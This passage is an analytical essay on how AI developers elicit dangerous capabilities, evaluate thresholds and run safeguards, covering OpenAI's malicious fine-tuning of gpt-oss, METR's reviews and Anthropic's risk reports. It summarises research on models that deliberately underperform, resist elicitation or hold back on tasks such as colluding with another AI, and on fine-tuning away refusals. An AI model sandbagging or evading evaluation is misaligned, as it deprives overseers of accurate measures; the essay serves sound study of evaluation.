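Other people had unrestricted access by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the safeguards, until April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on models. About 50,000 people had that access, and many of the firms that supplied them lacked adequate screening.

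Anthropic later had a model search the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, but 757 of these came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger, but concluded that other, similar gaps were more likely than it had supposed. It raised its February rating of the risk from very low to low.

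For eleven months, then, the assumption that safeguards would cover a dangerous model was false for a large group of people. This seems to have caused no harm, but not because the precaution worked. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and was pleasantly surprised that Anthropic disclosed them. Other developers have probably made mistakes too.

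A stolen copy of the model has no classifiers. The thief can run it elsewhere, remove its refusals and train it further. Security therefore matters as much to the precaution as any safeguard users can see, and it is much harder for outsiders to judge. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of OpenAI's system card, criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had put its High security controls in place, and adds that such a claim would be practically impossible to test from outside.

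Copying a model's abilities may not require its weights. In the same September 2026 report, Anthropic described a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and reproduce them in another model. A copy made this way may be weaker than the original, but Anthropic's classifiers and account bans don't apply to it.

A developer that openly releases a model's weights gives up this control deliberately. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard notes that passing the required tests might be difficult or impossible if users had a model's weights, since further training easily removes safeguards. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to know before release what an attacker could do with them, so it cannot use this reply to avoid elicitation.

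### Monitoring after release

OpenAI also relies on monitoring after release to catch some of what its tests missed, because its test scores are only lower bounds. It concluded that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. Even if some dangerous answers got past the safeguards, the company could expect to notice this pattern, ban the account and in extreme cases call the police before the person could do severe harm.

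This is a good argument for dangers that develop slowly. It is weaker for hacking, where an attack may be over within hours, and monitoring gives no protection once somebody has taken the model elsewhere. Monitoring also measures the uses a company detects rather than the model's abilities. A year without a detected attack might mean that the model is too weak to help, that nobody has seriously tried, or that someone tried and escaped notice.

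It also takes sustained effort. In May 2025 Anthropic described offline monitoring, in which slower but more accurate systems review past conversations, as an important backstop to its classifiers. By February 2026 Anthropic had made this monitoring a lower priority because it had not found the results actionable enough. That may have been a good use of staff time, but a developer that cites monitoring as a reason to worry less about its tests should say when it cuts back, as Anthropic did. In the contractor incident, the setting that turned off the classifiers also kept the traffic from reaching any review. As a result, according to The Next Web, nobody could have found the problem later without going back to the raw transcripts.

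### The cost of blocking legitimate users

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier will mostly stop people who mean no harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches it but also blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will stop about 100 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. Nobody sees the attacks the classifier prevents, but the biologists, doctors and students it blocks complain.

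OpenAI chose to risk blocking safe uses of ChatGPT agent rather than miss dangerous ones. In a set of examples it had selected for difficulty, about 35% of what its second-stage monitor flagged did not belong in the dangerous categories. The figure for ordinary traffic would be different. The experts who tested the safeguards also reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed unnecessarily cautious.

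Developers can reduce these errors without giving up protection. According to the essay for METR, early deployment helps because the company learns from customers' complaints where its classifiers are too crude. Anthropic gave much the same reason for activating ASL-3 before it was sure this was necessary. But a company can also satisfy its customers by blocking less. The Next Web reported that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models during 2026.

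Loosening safeguards may be right if they stopped useful research and prevented little harm. To know whether they did, the company has to estimate how much the model could help an attacker once the material is unblocked. A low score from a weak test would make the change look safer than it is.

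## Whether stronger elicitation changes a verdict: the tests of gpt-oss

All four replies are easier to accept if more thorough testing would rarely change a developer's verdict. In that case, a modest buffer would be enough, private tests would rarely reveal anything unexpected, skipped tests would matter little, and a developer could trust a low score when deciding which models need safeguards. The best-documented evidence dates from August 2025, when OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Because OpenAI could not add safeguards or withdraw access after release, it first tried to make the model as dangerous as an attacker could. It also invited outside experts to criticise the attempt and published its answers to them.

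### How OpenAI made a dangerous copy

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. The paper assumes an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, access to dangerous training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could train an existing one a good deal further.

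The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and found that this training could leave the model's general abilities intact.

OpenAI then trained separate versions of gpt-oss for biology and hacking. It trained the biology version to answer questions while using a web browser. The training material included public question sets, data made with Gryphon Scientific and browsing tasks from Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long online investigations. The model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team used o3 to insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

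The team trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model finds hidden text by breaking into a program or decoding a message. The model had a command line, security software and a browser that blocked websites containing the solutions. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

OpenAI did not fine-tune a version of gpt-oss for AI research because it thought the model was far from the threshold in that area and had already received extensive training on similar work.

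### Scores against o3 and other open models

Removing refusals raised the score sharply on one biology test. The released model scored about 0% on long-form questions about biological threats because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert score of about 20%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports more mixed results on the other tests.

| Biology test | Human score for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
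|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th percentile of experts) | Above |
| The same test | 80% (experts' most common answers) | Below |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published protocols | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | Below |

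In the tests by Wallace and colleagues, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models. On most biology tests, at least one of R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking already scored at or near its level. Nobody had fine-tuned those models for the tests, so the comparison probably understates their capabilities, which strengthens OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little to what attackers already had. The comparison doesn't show that gpt-oss was below the High threshold, since several open models could be dangerous at once. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a series of small advances could bring open models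 to High without any single release standing out.

On the professional hacking challenges, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. No model solved any of OpenAI's five simulated network attacks unaided.

These results are from 2025, and newer models have since surpassed that level of hacking ability. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its standard hacking suite. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

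### What extra effort added

The score gain from fine-tuning for hacking was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The model did not try to use it in 74% of cases, and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

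The team then tried training the model on successful solutions by a precursor to o3, and also tried a scaffold in which the model proposed several next actions and picked the best. Neither added more than four percentage points.

To estimate what many more attempts would achieve, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve in which the share of challenges solved after *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*).

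Here *p* is the success rate on one attempt, and *α* reflects how much the attempts differ. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent and this is the ordinary formula for repeated tries. If *α* is lower, the model keeps making the same mistakes, so with an *α* of 0.5, for example, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones.

They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching open-source code on their own computers, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The model card describes 16 attempts per challenge, so the estimate is probably a large extrapolation.

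For biology, the team asked many copies of the model the same multiple-choice question and took the most common answer, but accuracy didn't improve. Voting is a weak test of what repeated attempts can bring out. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A vote over many answers will nearly always choose the wrong one, whereas someone who can recognise the right answer has a 97% chance of seeing it within ten tries. Voting may be a fair model of a novice, but it is much less informative about an attacker who has some expertise or a good automated judge.

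AISI has since found much larger gains from letting models run longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They allowed 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as usual, had models summarise earlier work when they ran short of memory, and let them submit answers repeatedly. Larger token budgets substantially raised scores in several fields, including hacking. Newer models also reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may miss more of their ability.

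This effect can reverse a result. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that, across this attack and a shorter one on an industrial control system, models progressed by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, with no sign of levelling off.

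OpenAI's small gains are compatible with these findings. OpenAI mostly added training and short attempts, while AISI let each attempt run much longer. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across separate attempts helped least on tasks where a model has to build on its earlier actions. Longer runs might have helped gpt-oss, which often gave up too soon, or the model might have been too weak to make progress with the extra time. Either way, the gains from elicitation in 2025 are a poor guide to how much a 2026 model would gain.

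### METR's recommendations and OpenAI's answers

OpenAI showed an early draft of its method to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI's limit of 14 business days ruled out some of the most ambitious elicitation, such as spending months collecting expert data or building specialised scaffolds, before anyone could judge its value. METR was also not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI's threat model assumed. For instance, the scope excluded a biology start-up retraining the model extensively and publishing the new weights for others to build on.

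According to OpenAI, it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR broke down its own count by type:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

This adds up to eight, and the ninth is probably the request for clear criteria for the High level, which METR considered only partly met because OpenAI kept its thresholds private.

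Several of the requests concerned ProtocolQA, the test METR thought most likely to decide the verdict. METR asked for further checks on it, and OpenAI replaced an earlier version that had overestimated performance. METR also suggested training on tasks more like those in ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols in which o3 had inserted errors. The model still scored below the experts. This is the exchange's best evidence for the developers' side, because OpenAI put extra effort where its critics thought it mattered most and the verdict did not change.

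In the model card, OpenAI explains why it declined three urgent recommendations from reviewers. One was to use best-of-N testing, which generates several answers and selects the best, on every evaluation. OpenAI had already done some of these experiments elsewhere and saw "limited expected additional gains" from repeating everything. The evidence for this is good in hacking, where OpenAI tried a similar method and gained little, but thin in biology, where its published experiment used voting on a single multiple-choice test and did not cover ProtocolQA.

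A second recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided a unique safety signal, that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope. OpenAI's judgement is plausible, but it gave no data to support it.

OpenAI's choice to keep ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment could have affected the verdict more than another round of elicitation. If a model has to match experts on ProtocolQA to count as High, a poor result there can keep it below High however well it does on other tests. Dropping ProtocolQA still might not have changed the verdict, because gpt-oss also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, a test that OpenAI had created in response to the reviewers.

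The remaining recommendation concerned attackers who could put most questions to a more capable closed model and turn to gpt-oss when that model refuses. Reviewers wanted OpenAI to measure how well the combination would do. OpenAI answered that the calculation would reveal little about real malicious tasks, because its closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, apart from the long-form set. For example, o3 refused only 0.7% of the time in the hacking tests. But the low refusal rates mean only that the existing tests could not measure the danger. An attacker with an openly malicious request would meet more refusals, and would have more use for a model that never refuses.

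### The verdict and the remaining doubt

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, concluded that even the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss were below High in both biology and hacking.

The model card describes the biology tests as "maximum elicitation conditions", but it warns that more scaffolding or better elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance" on the hacking tests. The warning fits both sets of tests better than the phrase "maximum elicitation" does, because Wallace and colleagues list several things they had not done. Their training sets were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, although other researchers had improved results with scaffolds that divide work among several agents. They also had not restored the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data.

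OpenAI trained gpt-oss specifically for the dangerous tasks but did not do the same for o3, and gpt-oss still generally scored lower. This is good evidence that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3. It does not show that o3 was itself below the threshold, and critics had already challenged OpenAI's explanation for concluding that it was.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, was not convinced. In his post on the release, *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, he put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High in biology at perhaps 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. He thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job for a low or moderate amount of effort, but had not done much research into how to elicit biological abilities.

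Greenblatt's main objection was that models at this level might already meet the definition of High, and that OpenAI's tests did not rule this out. Better elicitation would resolve only part of this objection. He tentatively supported the release, partly for its value to safety research, though he estimated that it might cause around 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation.

Some replies to his post argued that the tests exaggerated the danger. One commenter thought OpenAI had tuned the model heavily for benchmarks and that it was much weaker in practice. Another, who had laboratory experience, pointed out that no written test measures whether someone can hold a pipette without contaminating a sample.

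### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Nobody knows the full extent of gpt-oss's capabilities, so researchers can't check OpenAI's elicitation against a known answer. They can avoid this problem by hiding an ability in a model and testing whether elicitation recovers it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks that call for long answers, such as programming, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

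The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. If many were wrong, adding more of the same quality didn't raise performance to the model's true level. When the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, as long as the examples weren't too poor.

Later work used password-locked models to compare elicitation methods. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, failed.

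Le and colleagues got better results by changing the steering method. They recorded a model's internal activity when it performed well and when it underperformed, then set the activity to the level seen in good performance. Across eleven locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost score on multiple-choice questions, as much as fine-tuning did. The method failed on models with a different kind of lock, which keeps rerouting internal activity as the model runs. It also needs a few examples of the model performing well, which an evaluator may not have when nobody knows how to trigger the ability.

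In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two teams against each other. One trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and the other tried to identify which ones did. After 160 hours without training the models, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train them, it classified two correctly.

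Recovering a hidden ability was much easier than detecting one. Training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored full performance in every underperforming model. Prompting was unreliable, and neither removing refusals nor training on other tests worked. This counts against testing only a "helpful-only" version and supports OpenAI's decision to add training on the dangerous tasks themselves. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that has developed its own reasons to underperform.

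Training can recover a model's full ability even when nobody can demonstrate the task as well as the model could perform it. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) reports experiments in which weaker models supervised stronger ones on mathematics, science and programming. Training on the weak supervisor's examples disrupted the stronger model's pattern of underperforming, and reinforcement learning then recovered its full ability. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always taught the model to exploit the supervisor's mistakes. The method worked only when the model could not tell training from real use.

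OpenAI's method relied mainly on reinforcement learning. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that specially trained models could resist this kind of elicitation in a simulation of OpenAI's biology set-up, though training on good examples quickly restored the suppressed ability. There is no sign that gpt-oss resisted elicitation in this way.

These experiments mostly favour the developers, because a little training of the right kind usually recovers a hidden ability. But Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that many earlier test models had secrets so easy to extract that success with those models is weak evidence about more capable ones. The experiments also leave out a large part of under-elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that fine-tuning a model does not reveal what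 it would gain from tools, scaffolds or a training run large enough to teach it something new.

### What elicitation can bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. One is to estimate the most human attackers could get from a model, with evaluators standing in for the attackers. The other is to estimate the worst the model might do of its own accord.

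For human attackers, OpenAI's results probably set a rough upper limit on what an amateur could have done with gpt-oss in August 2025, because its team had some of the best training methods in the world. The results are less informative about what a well-funded state could have done.

That ceiling also rises as public methods improve, and a developer cannot then recall open weights. Redwood Research points out that no team of evaluators can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community". A developer therefore has to forecast future improvements before release and leave a safety margin for them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise calls for developers to consider the many versions of a model that others might make, and it treats worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before release.

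Estimating an upper limit on what a model could do by itself is harder, because more skilled evaluators don't necessarily solve the problem. Training removes deliberate underperformance only if the model also underperforms during training and scores worse for doing so. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model on five and tests it on the rest. Training may not change a model that holds back only on a task in the second group, such as colluding with another AI. Its low score would then look like inability despite the fine-tuning. Training also helps less when a model's best strategy is one that no human would think to demonstrate or know how to reward.

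## Verdicts at thresholds where stronger safeguards are not ready

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it already had stronger safeguards ready, so it could apply them without first proving that the model was dangerous. A developer can't do this if the safeguards for a threshold don't exist yet. If it finds that a model has crossed the threshold, it has to withhold the model, break its own policy or rewrite the policy. The release then depends on the verdict, which may be wrong if the elicitation was weak.

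With the inexpensive safeguards in the earlier example, the developer should act whenever the probability of danger, *p*, is above 1.25%. If the only protection is a long pause that prevents the same 80% of the harm from a dangerous model but costs half as much as that harm, acting is worthwhile only when *p* is above 62.5%. A company that puts *p* at 10% and a critic who puts it at 90% now reach opposite decisions, so they have to settle their argument about elicitation. The company also has a reason to prefer a low estimate of *p*, because it would bear much of the cost of a pause while the public would bear most of the harm.

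### Pressure on the verdicts

Anthropic set two thresholds of this kind in March 2025, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One was for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and the other was for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the 2026 policy, wrote that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at these levels. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that it would have much the same effect.

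Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company and, in Karnofsky's view, would have done the public little good. He called the resulting pressures on risk assessment "distortive". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

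His admission of pressure is credible because it reflects badly on his employer, though it also helps his case for changing the policy. His assurance about the judgment calls is harder to rely on, since people under pressure are poor judges of how it affects them. Pressure can also affect elicitation without any dishonesty, because evaluators will check an alarming score for mistakes but have less reason to spend another week on better prompts after a reassuring one.

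### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

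For novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards to a wider range of uses. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, that developers should be able to argue strongly that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably bypass the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. This would probably mean security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic does not promise to reach on its own.

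Anthropic's policy still commits it to delaying development, but only under certain conditions. Anthropic will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, Anthropic will also delay until it matches them. If several companies are close together and some are careless, the policy does not require a pause, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider one.

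The new policy also introduced risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In each one, it must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic finds the risk from the industry's models to be high but goes ahead partly because other companies would impose much of it anyway, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report if that comparison plays a major role in the decision.

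Anthropic must still discuss in each report whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds. The main change is in what happens if it believes it has.

### Honesty without a penalty

Karnofsky expects the change to make honest reports easier to write. Under the old policy, Anthropic would constantly have had to argue either that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards were good enough, because the alternative was a pause it did not want. He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can neither make a good case that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. A rule that allows only two verdicts works badly in that zone, and he expects companies to remain there for a long time.

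The counterargument is that the penalty was useful. Karnofsky himself credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than they would otherwise have been. He says this worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable, whereas the security required at the higher thresholds was out of reach. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to keep staff working towards the new goals. Those pressures may be enough to get a safeguard built, but they are a weak reason to hold back a profitable model. Karnofsky concedes that the text of the policy does little to ensure that the risk reports are any good.

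The effect of dropping the old rule depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Karnofsky does not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, the old rule offered little protection and gave evaluators a strong reason to avoid a finding that would require a pause. If a pause was a real possibility, Anthropic has given up a protection for the public in exchange for more candid reports. Karnofsky notes that the old policy always allowed for revision if competitors did not make similar commitments, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for people reading it as a firm promise.

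Candour also does less good if it changes nothing. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic essentially conceded versions of his objections at several points in its August 2026 risk report but left its conclusions unchanged.

### The survey behind the Opus 4.6 verdict

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. Most of the company's automated tests of this ability had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

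The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. In effect, Anthropic was asking its staff to estimate the elicitation gap. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have been counted as judging the model to be below the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

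Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no. Anthropic told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected the company to correct the report.

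METR had seen only summaries of these conversations, and nothing in them suggested strong pressure. But contacting only the people who gave the alarming answer can bias a result even without pressure. Suppose that 12 of 16 people think a model is below a threshold and 4 think it is above, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people will answer "above", three of them by mistake. If the company contacts only those six, it will correct the three mistakes and count three people as "above" instead of the true four, because nobody checked the person who wrongly answered "below". Contacting a few people from each side would reduce the problem.

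The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Anthropic told participants that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the higher safety level in or out, and the heading of the table containing the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work, as it had found in a randomized trial with software developers. It was especially sceptical that staff could judge the upper limits of elicitation for a model they had not used much.

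METR was also uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low, even if the verdict was right. AI could run all the experiments and write all the code while people chose the direction of research. That would fall short of full automation but might still speed up progress enormously.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Further evidence that Anthropic shared privately, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped but was not sufficient. METR also relied substantially on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science.

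This outcome supports Anthropic's judgement more than its method, because a developer doesn't have months of public use as evidence when it decides whether to release a model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz had similarly thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but wrote that its process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on to get the right answer for Opus 5.

### From test scores to the pace of research

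Anthropic has since changed both the threshold for AI research and the evidence it uses. In February 2026 its working definition of the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. It revised the definition in April and again in July.

In the July version, either of two conditions is enough. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress is, or seems about to be, twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and that automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling the rate means squaring the yearly growth factor, so if computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold.

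Anthropic specified in July that a large contribution from AI does not meet the second condition if overall progress stays at its usual pace. If progress would have slowed to a third of that pace without AI tools, the tools could triple the speed of research without triggering the condition. Anthropic argues that there could then be good reason to expect the trend to continue instead of accelerating. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but the usual pace may already be fast enough to make models dangerous before safeguards are ready. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define.

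When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it skipped its older automated tests of AI research because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. The most important evidence came from Anthropic's own use of the model before release. Staff did not find it close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones, and internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of progress due to AI. METR's outside testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion.

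Evidence from daily use avoids some of the problems critics found in 2025. Researchers have a strong incentive to get the most out of a model when they use it for their own work, and they can spend far longer on it than a test allows. But if they have not yet learned to use it well, its effect on their progress will understate its capability, much as a poor scaffold lowers a test score. Outsiders can also check less of this evidence, because Anthropic removed many of the internal measures from the public version of its August risk report.

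In August, Anthropic rated the risk low but said it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had stopped being useful and it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration. The dispute continued after the next release, in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed Anthropic's verdict on that model under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's name for the risk from automated research.

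### A new definition of help with novel weapons

Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-2, on 26 May 2026. It said the new wording better matched the danger it was worried about.

| | February 2026 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
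| Help from the model | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Replacing one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to use |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and judged it below CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

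That sounds much like the help described in the February definition. It does not prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, because Anthropic did not say that the help extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19. The new definition is stricter on one point, since it covers less destructive weapons. But it requires much more of the model, because a model can save an expert team months of work without replacing the specialist that the team lacks.

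The timing invites suspicion, but Anthropic may have been trying to clarify a vague threshold, "significant help", that it had to apply to a borderline model. It also disclosed the change in its policy and gave it a section of the August risk report. It could have answered the suspicion by publishing a verdict on Mythos 5 under both definitions.

This verdict mattered less than it would have under the old policy, because Anthropic expanded the safeguards on Mythos 5 anyway, restricting access to biology research that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. These restrictions are close to what version 3 requires once a model crosses CB-2, so Anthropic had again acted before it was certain. The precaution also caused false alarms for users. To reduce them, Anthropic in August cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Fable 5, the public version of the model, by about 85%. It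 still blocked virology and toxicology work with possible harmful uses, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

The expanded safeguards do not provide the security against state-backed theft that Anthropic recommends to the industry at this level. If Anthropic decided that a model had crossed CB-2, it would also have to say in a risk report whether it met that recommendation. So the company still has a reason to prefer finding that a model is below the threshold, even though it no longer faces a pause.

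### The evidence on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and kept the expanded safeguards. The automated tests did little to support the verdict. On the RNA design task from Dyno Therapeutics, the model passed the first of Anthropic's two marks for notable ability, and one of its prediction attempts beat the best human. In a second test, the model had to predict which altered protein shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. Using only its own reasoning, it passed Anthropic's mark by beating a specialised protein model. Anthropic considers such abilities necessary for crossing CB-2 but far from sufficient.

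The verdict therefore depended on people who had worked with the model. Experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with it and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third expert gave it 0.

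A spread that wide makes the average hard to interpret. The third chemist may have noticed errors that the others missed, or may have got less out of the model. If the difference came from skill in using the model, the higher ratings are the better guide, because an attacker could learn to use it equally well.

Another exercise came closer to testing whether the model could replace a specialist. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their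 lack of expertise. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

This is the strongest published evidence against the verdict. It isn't decisive, because a specialist in plant disease is not necessarily one of the world's few hundred leading weapons-relevant experts, and a written plan for defending crops is far from a working weapon. The specialists also noticed technical problems that the model had missed.

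Anthropic based its conclusion on four weaknesses in Mythos 5.1: it rarely had novel ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature, and gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses. Better prompts and scaffolds reduced these problems somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". Critics of weak elicitation should want developers to report this, although Anthropic did not say how much effort it meant.

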